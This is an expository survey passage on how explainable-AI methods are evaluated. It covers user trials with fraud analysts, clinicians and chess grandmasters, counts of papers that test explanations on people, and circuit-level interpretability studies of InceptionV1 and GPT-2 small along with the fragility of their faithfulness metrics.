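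## From 2021: trials with professionals on real tasks, and how rare they remain

In the 2017 taxonomy, the most direct evidence about an explanation comes from people using it in their own work. The early experiments relied mostly on students and online workers. From 2021 a few research groups recruited professionals instead, and adding explanations usually helped them little more than the AI's prediction alone.

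### Fraud analysts and online payments

Online shops often use a model to score each payment for its risk of fraud. The system automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and analysts decide the cases in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested whether explanations help analysts make these decisions. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

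Three professional analysts accepted or declined 1,300 real transactions, half of them fraudulent. For 200 transactions they saw only the payment details, and for another 200 they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900 they saw the details, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, with those that raised suspicion in red and those that lowered it in green. The researchers could measure what the explanations added because they had included transactions with a score but no explanation.

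The analysts were right 62% of the time with the payment details alone. When they also saw the score, they worked faster but their accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. When they saw explanations as well, their accuracy was between 57% and 60%. The fall was significant only at the study's lenient threshold (p = 0.08), and the partial recovery was not significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, repeated the trial with the same three analysts and a more realistic design (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022). This time 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the shop's real review queue, and analysts could pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Two conditions were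 placebos. One showed randomly chosen features as the explanation, and the other showed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

They also changed the measure of success, because accuracy treats a declined $20 order and an approved $2,000 fraud as equal mistakes. With the values they chose, the new measure is

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders declined + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

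A legitimate order counts for four times its value because the customer will probably buy more later. Declining it costs less than that, since many customers pay another way. If the shop approves a fraudulent order, it loses the goods and pays a surcharge, and it may attract more fraud.

In an invented example, an analyst reviews ten orders of $100, two of them fraudulent, and gets two wrong. The analyst's accuracy is 80% whichever two they are, but the shop's loss varies. If the analyst declines one legitimate order and approves one fraud, the shop loses $380 out of a possible $3,200, or 12%. If the analyst catches both frauds but declines two legitimate orders, it loses $160, or 5%.

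| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
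| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

(The 2022 times include a penalty of ten minutes for each case passed to a senior colleague.)

In 2022 the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving anything, and real explanations did no better than the placebos. Analysts still felt surer with the real ones, saying they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. They rated the placebos poorly, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a bad one, but this didn't change how well they decided.

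Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions drastically different from those of the first trial. The score's effect did reverse, lowering accuracy in 2021 and raising it in 2022, but the findings on explanations differed less. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier researchers credited explanations with a statistically significant gain in accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither trial found good evidence that explanations improve on a score alone. So many details changed between the trials that nobody can say which change reversed the score's effect.

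The second trial is better, but it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score and 38% with SHAP, and the margin of error on that difference is roughly 16 points. The conditions also ran in a fixed order. SHAP was the first explanation and the placebos came last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos. Accuracy is a poor guide because approving every transaction would have been about 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any of the seven conditions.

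In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations helped them decide where to look. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to their organisation's past decisions. They also suggested rearranging the screen around the relevant information so they would not have to scan everything.

Some of these researchers had better results when they built a tool for a particular task. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching submitted papers with suitable reviewers. The tool highlighted similar sentences in the paper and the reviewer's profile. Although it did not explain a model, people did better with it than with model explanations or no highlighting. This is one result from a simplified setting, but it fits what the fraud analysts asked for.

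### Clinicians and a biased model

The fraud trials tested whether explanations improve ordinary decisions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether an explanation lets a professional notice that a model has gone wrong, which is closer to the 2017 argument from incompleteness. Their study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2023.

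The question mattered in practice because the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians could review it. The researchers recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Each read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause.

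Participants first saw two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap on the X-ray showing which areas the model had relied on. According to the trial's registration, as copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, each participant saw one of three biases. One model always predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, another heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third COPD when the X-ray had been through a certain image filter.

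Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy rose or fell from there, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7.

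The heatmaps made the model's flaws easy to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one that highlights the patient's bones and not the lungs. The researchers had trained this model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such behaviour and stop relying on the model, but that "this was surprisingly not the case".

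This is the strongest trial of the group. It had far more participants than the fraud studies, assigned them to conditions at random, and had a comparison group that saw the same predictions without explanations. It also contained an error that the explanation revealed to someone who knew what to look for, though many clinicians apparently did not know.

The result applies to heatmaps in an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with a real patient. Other kinds of explanation might also be clearer. The rule about asthma in the pneumonia project was a plain sentence, but a clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to work out that the model is guessing the patient's age. The clinicians were also diagnosing one patient at a time. The study did not test whether heatmaps help someone decide if a hospital should buy the model, and a person who looked through a hundred of them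 for that purpose might well have asked why the bones were so often highlighted.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

For a scientist, an explanation may be the goal rather than an aid to a decision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract knowledge of this kind from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Been Kim co-wrote the paper, which PNAS published in 2025.

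The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for vectors, lists of numbers that each describe a pattern and might correspond to a chess concept. They kept a vector only if another AI system could learn the concept from examples and the concept contained something that human games do not. They then showed positions illustrating each concept to four grandmasters, identified in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The players tried some positions on their own, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions, on which all four did better.

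The study chose its participants and task well. The players were among the best in the world, and finding a good move in a difficult position is what they do for a living. It would have been much easier to show that AlphaZero's play contains ideas that amateurs don't know.

The study is a weak test of whether the concepts caused the improvement, because it had only four players and compared each one's later score with their own earlier score. The players may have improved through practice, or because the later positions happened to be easier. They may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as looking for surprising quiet moves, without learning any particular concept. A comparison group could study the same number of AlphaZero's solutions, drawn from positions unrelated to the concept. If that group improved just as much, the improvement could not be credited to the concepts.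 The study is best read as a demonstration that such a transfer of knowledge may be possible, but it is still an unusually serious attempt to show that experts can learn something from the contents of a neural network.

### How much explanations add to a prediction

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight included participants who were not medical experts, and another only surveyed clinicians' opinions. In a third, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and because the conditions came in a fixed order, some of the improvement may be due to practice.

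Each of these trials compared professionals who had an AI's prediction with professionals who had the prediction and an explanation. The explanation added 0.8 points to the neurosurgeons' accuracy, 1.5 points to the clinicians' when the model was accurate, and about 2 points when it was biased. For the fraud analysts in 2022, the change was between −1.3 and +1.0 points. The 2021 fraud trial had larger gains, of 5 to 9 points, but on an artificial mix of transactions and from a very low starting point. None of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. A fair estimate is that the common kinds of explanation, heatmaps and lists of features, add between zero and two percentage points to a professional's accuracy. The trials are too few and too different for a formal average to mean much.

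Studies with more positive results tend to have designs that favour the explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the AI advice in the experiment was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that is merely persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could have different effects.

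Like the second fraud trial, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a placebo. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions to produce a false explanation, without telling the clinicians. Ten cases are very few, but the control takes little effort and almost any study could include it.

Almost none of these trials include the comparison that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended in 2017, with explanations written by people. Neither fraud trial included it, nor did the test with neurosurgeons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment with 101 physicians, compared three formats of advice from a language model with no advice, but not with advice from a colleague. The JAMA study came closest, as its ninth and last patient came with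 a consultation from a hypothetical colleague, but this was only one case per participant, and the study's main results do not use it.

Without a human-written explanation as a baseline, researchers can't tell whether a small effect reflects a poor explanation or a task where explanations help little. If doctors gained 10 points from a colleague's note and 1 from a heatmap, the heatmap would be a poor explanation. If they gained only 1 point from the note as well, explanations of any kind would help little on that task, and researchers could stop trying to improve them for it.

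### Counting the papers that test on people

The best-known count comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). With a librarian's help, the team searched the Scopus database for titles and abstracts that mention explainable AI or similar terms and found 18,254 papers and preprints, excluding reviews. They then searched these for phrases that suggest a test with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", which left 253. Three people scored each of these papers. They found that 16 were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation and 128 had one. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

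That figure is almost certainly too low. The second search kept a paper only if its title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list doesn't include "study", so the search would miss a paper with "we conducted a user study" in its abstract unless the paper also used one of the other phrases there or in its title. The same is true of a paper with "we recruited 200 participants" in its abstract.

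Other searches confirm that the count missed many studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to July 2022 alone, with the yearly number rising from 6 in 2018 to 84 in 2021. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 68 user studies on saliency maps alone, in 52 publications. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would be only 7%. This is a reasonable defence of their general conclusion, but it doesn't support the "fewer than 1%" in their title.

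They also read the 237 relevant papers more closely. All of these papers used words that suggest human involvement, but 46% did not test their explanations on anyone. Some said their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment, a habit Doshi-Velez and Kim had criticised in 2017. Among the 128 papers that did involve people, 13 did not say how many took part. Many used college students to test tools meant for doctors or pilots, and many simply asked people whether they found the explanation explainable.

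The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, reports a much higher share. They collected 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. By this count, 11% of the papers included a user study, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 77% proposed a new method.

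To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). That is a small check for a figure as low as 11%. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, the measured share would be about 12% even if no paper had one. The error rate on this question is probably lower, because a user study is easy to recognise, but the 11% is still a rough figure. The 56% is a count of claims, and the language model did not judge whether the tests were any good.

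The two shares differ for several reasons:

- **The papers counted.** Scopus covers every field, so the 18,254 papers include many that presumably just apply an existing explanation method to, say, crop yields or machine faults. The conference papers are mostly about explanation itself.
- **The method of detection.** Suh and colleagues could find a human study only if the title or abstract mentioned it in the right words. Moshkovitz and colleagues put their questions to the language model about each paper's claims and methods, so a small study deep in the text could count.
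- **The venues left out.** Researchers in human-computer interaction run user studies more often, and their conferences were not part of the 617. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), which did search those conferences along with the machine-learning ones, found 97 papers with user studies in five years.

Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five evaluated explanations with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. The share of machine-learning papers on explanations that include user evaluations is therefore probably between a tenth and a fifth. The share is lower among all papers that mention explainable AI, perhaps a few per cent.

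None of these counts shows how many of the studies were application-grounded. In the position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of user studies instead. All 607 papers they analysed had a user study, so that figure doesn't measure how common user studies are. They found that most of the studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. Most also poorly reflected real users and applications.

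By these standards the second fraud trial is exceptional, despite having only three analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that trials with domain experts on real tasks are rare, and that those that exist often have flaws. In one flawed trial they cite, five anaesthetists used a system with SHAP explanations to predict dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. The doctors did better with the system than without it, but no group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the explanations may not have helped.

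### Why there are so few

Cost is a good explanation for the lack of trials with doctors or fraud analysts. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, anecdotally, that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive, and the researchers behind the fraud trials have called for more efficient ways to evaluate explanations. Cost is a less convincing reason for having no human test at all, because a modest experiment with laypeople costs much less than training many of the models that researchers try to explain.

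Incentives probably matter more. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) argues that publishing culture in computer science discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially if the methods fail, because such papers contain no new method. The counts fit this explanation, since more than three quarters of the conference papers proposed a method, and in about half of the publications on saliency maps the user study was an addition to a technical innovation. A researcher who has just invented a method also has little reason to look for a strong baseline. Pičulin and colleagues ask the AI community both to run better user studies and to give more credit for good ones.

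Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly blame unclear goals. Only 11% of the papers they counted formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had not evaluated faithfulness or had just assumed it. Yet 76% said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. They may be right, but the fraud analysts also felt more confident in their decisions when given explanations that did not improve those decisions.

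Jessica Hullman and colleagues make a related argument in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025). They want researchers to state which decision an explanation should improve and to specify the possible actions, outcomes and payoffs, as in statistical decision theory. Researchers can then calculate, before recruiting anybody, the most that the explanation could improve an ideal decision-maker's choices. For the fraud task, they would calculate how much less revenue a perfectly rational analyst would lose with the six features and the score than with the score alone.

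The calculation could prevent many pointless trials, but it is awkward to use in cases like this one. An explanation of a score is computed from the model and the payment details, so an ideal analyst who already knew both would learn nothing new from it. The explanation might still help real analysts by pointing to a detail they would have overlooked. Only an experiment can show whether it does, so the calculation can help researchers choose experiments but can't replace them.

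The remaining explanation is that many papers don't need a user study because they make no claim about users. The 2017 paper supports this, since Doshi-Velez and Kim asked only that the evaluation match the claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues also accept a version of this defence. They criticise methods that claim to help people, but exempt research on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding. The exemption could cover a good deal of the field, because 19% of the papers they counted concerned mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network through its internal computations.

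But it cannot account for most of the gap. In the same count, 76% of papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete use for their explanations, about seven times the share that tested them on people. Discussing a use is weaker than claiming to have achieved it, and researchers can test some uses themselves, such as finding a bug in a model. Even so, many researchers seem to want credit for useful explanations without showing that they are useful. Most of their papers report tests of faithfulness, but these don't show that an explanation is useful, because it can be accurate and still not help, like the heatmap that correctly showed the model had used an old patient's bones.

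Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would first run an experiment with people to show that an automatic score predicts how well users do on a particular task. They could then rely on the score for that task. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim had set much the same condition for using scores that don't involve people.

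## From 2020: circuit research and its own tests of a good explanation

Moshkovitz and colleagues partly exempted research on model internals from their criticism. Researchers in that field had already made their own case for judging explanations without users. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), a team at the AI company OpenAI, proposed studying neural networks the way biologists study organisms. They wanted to make true statements about a network and test them by predicting what happens when someone changes it.

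### Neural networks as objects of natural science

Most interpretability research at the time tried to explain a whole network's behaviour in simple terms. Olah and colleagues instead examined single neurons, the small units that make up a network, and the weights that connect them. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

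- **Features.** The basic units of a network are features, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each feature corresponds to a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, and often to a single neuron.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read algorithms off those weights.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues said that their evidence for this was only anecdotal.

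One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars with a neuron that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, presumably to save space. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and it makes circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

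Their most careful example was a family of neurons that seem to detect curves, for which they gave seven arguments. Images generated to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate it most. The neuron also responds to artificial curves at the expected angle. As a photograph is rotated, the neuron's activity fades and the neuron for the next angle becomes active. The neuron's incoming weights form a recognisable method of detecting curves, and later neurons that use its output detect circles and other curved shapes. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had described, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

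The evidence is strong because the arguments have different weaknesses. For example, the photographs might share something besides curves, but the artificial images contain little else. The rebuilt detector is especially strong evidence, since one based on a wrong account of the algorithm would probably not have worked. Olah and colleagues concede that the neurons may occasionally respond to something other than curves.

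Researchers from deep learning often wanted to judge interpretability research by a benchmark, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues thought that these standards tend to measure whether a method is useful, not whether anyone is learning true statements about the network. They preferred the standard of natural science, in which a claim must be falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if the weights change. Such predictions are possible for a small part of a network, though a whole network is too complicated. Each claim therefore covers very little, but they hoped that researchers could eventually build claims about whole models out of claims about circuits.

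Circuit researchers show little interest in users, but their goal partly fits the 2017 argument, since Doshi-Velez and Kim listed scientific understanding among the situations that call for explanations. However, Doshi-Velez and Kim also defined interpretability by what a human can understand, and a statement about a network may be true even if nobody can follow it.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

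The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They asked how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

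A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

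A simple method is enough for this task: find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues looked for this method in the model's attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's direct contribution to the output with what the same head had contributed on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

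| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
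| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name that they pick out |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name mover heads are disabled |

When the researchers disabled all the name mover heads, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Removing a part of a network therefore doesn't always reveal what the part normally does, which complicates any test that works by removal.

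### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating, or disabling, the heads outside it and checking whether the circuit could still do the task. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The average no longer shows which name was repeated, but it keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

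Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the whole model and *C* the circuit. The measure of faithfulness is

|F(M) − F(C)|

and it should be small. The model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 4 (the numbers are invented). A circuit that contains only one route is perfectly faithful. But if someone disables that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit drops to 0 while the model still scores 4. The test of completeness looks for such differences. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit,

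|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search designed to find the worst subsets produced differences of up to 3.09, which is most of the original 3.56. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test.

Minimality means that the circuit contains no idle parts. For each head *v* there should be some set *K* of other heads for which

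|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set *K* is needed because a head with a backup may seem useless until the backup is gone. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the model's original score. This is a lenient threshold, especially as the researchers could choose a favourable *K* for each head.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, but tests on random subsets quickly showed that it was less complete. Someone measuring only faithfulness would have chosen the worse explanation. In the search for the worst subsets, however, the two circuits did about equally badly.

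The most convincing test was a prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should struggle when both names appear twice. The researchers added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the text, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without them. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the model does with them. Still, this was a test the explanation could have failed, which is what Olah and colleagues had asked for.

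### Whether people need to validate these tests

In the terms of the 2017 taxonomy, faithfulness, completeness and minimality are functionally-grounded measures, which Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to validate with people first. Nobody had shown that people understand a circuit better if it scores well on these three tests. The exception for immature methods could reasonably cover the work in 2022, but it becomes a weaker excuse as the field grows. (Under the later usage that equates functionally-grounded evaluation with faithfulness, the requirement disappears.)

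Circuit researchers can reasonably reply that faithfulness concerns what the model does, which people can't judge by looking at an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a system trained on human-written explanations to justify each of a model's decisions in writing. The text may be very convincing, but nothing guarantees that it describes how the model decided. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

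On this view, human judgement is the wrong way to validate a faithfulness score, because most readers would probably approve of the three-step method for finding "Mary" whether or not GPT-2 uses it. The tests of saliency maps had already shown that some convincing pictures hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's weights.

The reply succeeds for the claim that these 26 heads produce most of the behavior being explained. Disabling the other heads tests that claim far better than anybody's opinion does. But a faithfulness score still needs some kind of validation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every test of faithfulness is therefore a proxy that rests on assumptions, and its conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

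The reply does not cover the claim that people can understand the circuit. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit as a part of the model that is responsible for a behaviour and understandable to humans, but their three tests check only whether it is responsible. The whole network would score perfectly on faithfulness and completeness, though nobody can understand it. Minimality excludes parts that do nothing, but a circuit of 10,000 heads could still pass if every head contributed to the behaviour.

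The scores also depend only on which heads are in the circuit, so swapping the labels "name mover" and "duplicate token" throughout the explanation would leave all three scores unchanged. The researchers supported the labels separately. For instance, they checked what the name mover heads would output for a given name, and that name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the label is accurate, but it doesn't show that a reader who learns the labels understands the model better.

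Researchers could test that by giving people the account of the circuit and asking them to predict GPT-2's answers to new kinds of sentence, with a comparison group that sees only examples of its answers. This would be forward simulation, and nobody would have to judge faithfulness by eye. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg themselves say that one use of explanations is to learn a better internal model for future decisions. Scores computed without people may be a poor guide to whether an explanation helps with this, as *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) found for an earlier generation of explanation methods.

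### Asking people what a unit responds to

Some researchers did run such experiments, but on single units rather than circuits. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the generated images that Olah and colleagues had used as their first argument about curves. For this test, they adapted forward simulation, which they credited to Doshi-Velez and Kim. Participants in the main condition saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more.

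In the first experiment, ten people saw generated images, real photographs or no examples. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline, but people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with generated images. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, at 91% with photographs and 72% with generated images.

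Experts on such networks did no better than laypeople, which is encouraging for large, cheap studies with lay participants. Units that researchers had chosen as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones. This weakens the suspicion that published examples are unusually clear.

The results don't refute the argument about curves, because an image can be good evidence for a specialist and still be a poor way to tell other people what a unit does. Olah and colleagues valued generated images because everything in them is there to activate the neuron, which establishes a causal link that photographs can't.

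The task was also as easy as the researchers could make it, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activity. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) examined how much this mattered in a much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers on 767 units from nine vision models, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as examples, people were right roughly 80% of the time for every model. Larger models and larger training sets brought no improvement, and the newest designs did worse than InceptionV1, then almost a decade old.

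For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were real photographs, and nearly to chance when they were generated images. Nothing in the units' activity suggested a different kind of behaviour at that level, so the harder test seems fair. People who appear to understand a unit may therefore understand only how it responds to a tiny share of images. A label such as "dog head detector" could be accurate for the strongest responses but uninformative about the rest.

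Testing every unit of InceptionV1 this way would have cost about $25,000, so the group looked for a substitute. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), let a program do the matching task. It uses a measure of visual similarity that other researchers had fitted to human judgements. Let *q⁺* be the photograph that activates the unit strongly and *q⁻* the one that activates it weakly, and let *E⁺* and *E⁻* be the two sets of examples. If *s* is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the program's chance of choosing correctly is

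p = σ( α × [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

where σ turns any number into a probability and α sets how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of photographs.

The researchers then compared the score with the human results. The correlation was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units, where noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect score to about 0.82. They also used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two models, and 236 new participants did much better on the easy ones. After these checks, they applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate models tend to have less interpretable units.

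Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this order in 2017, and circuit research has no equivalent for faithfulness or minimality. Even so, the experiments validated the score only for the easy version of the task. A researcher who wanted to know how well people understand a unit's ordinary behaviour would need to validate it again. Participants can also match pictures without saying what a unit detects. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

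### Faithfulness scores that change with the method

In November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, described the field's standards as still evolving and proposed a common framework for evaluating its claims. The faithfulness score illustrates why researchers want one. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit while varying details of the ablation. The original score was 87%, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the correct name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, and a negative score means that it ranks the wrong name higher.

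One choice is whether to replace a head's whole output or only its connections to particular later components. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing whole outputs. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, which fits the description better, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were generally lower when they took the replacement values from a single other sentence instead of an average. Scores also changed with the number of sentences in the average.

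The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2 (again invented). Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if researchers average the differences first. If they calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, they get (75% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 137.5%. The 100% score hides a poor match on both sentences. Miller and colleagues found this problem in the real circuit, which reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences.

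They argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and demonstrate this on a tiny network built from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the network carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used values from other inputs, but graded them against the circuit that zeros would give. All three fell short on that test, but scored perfectly when graded against the circuit that values from other inputs would give.

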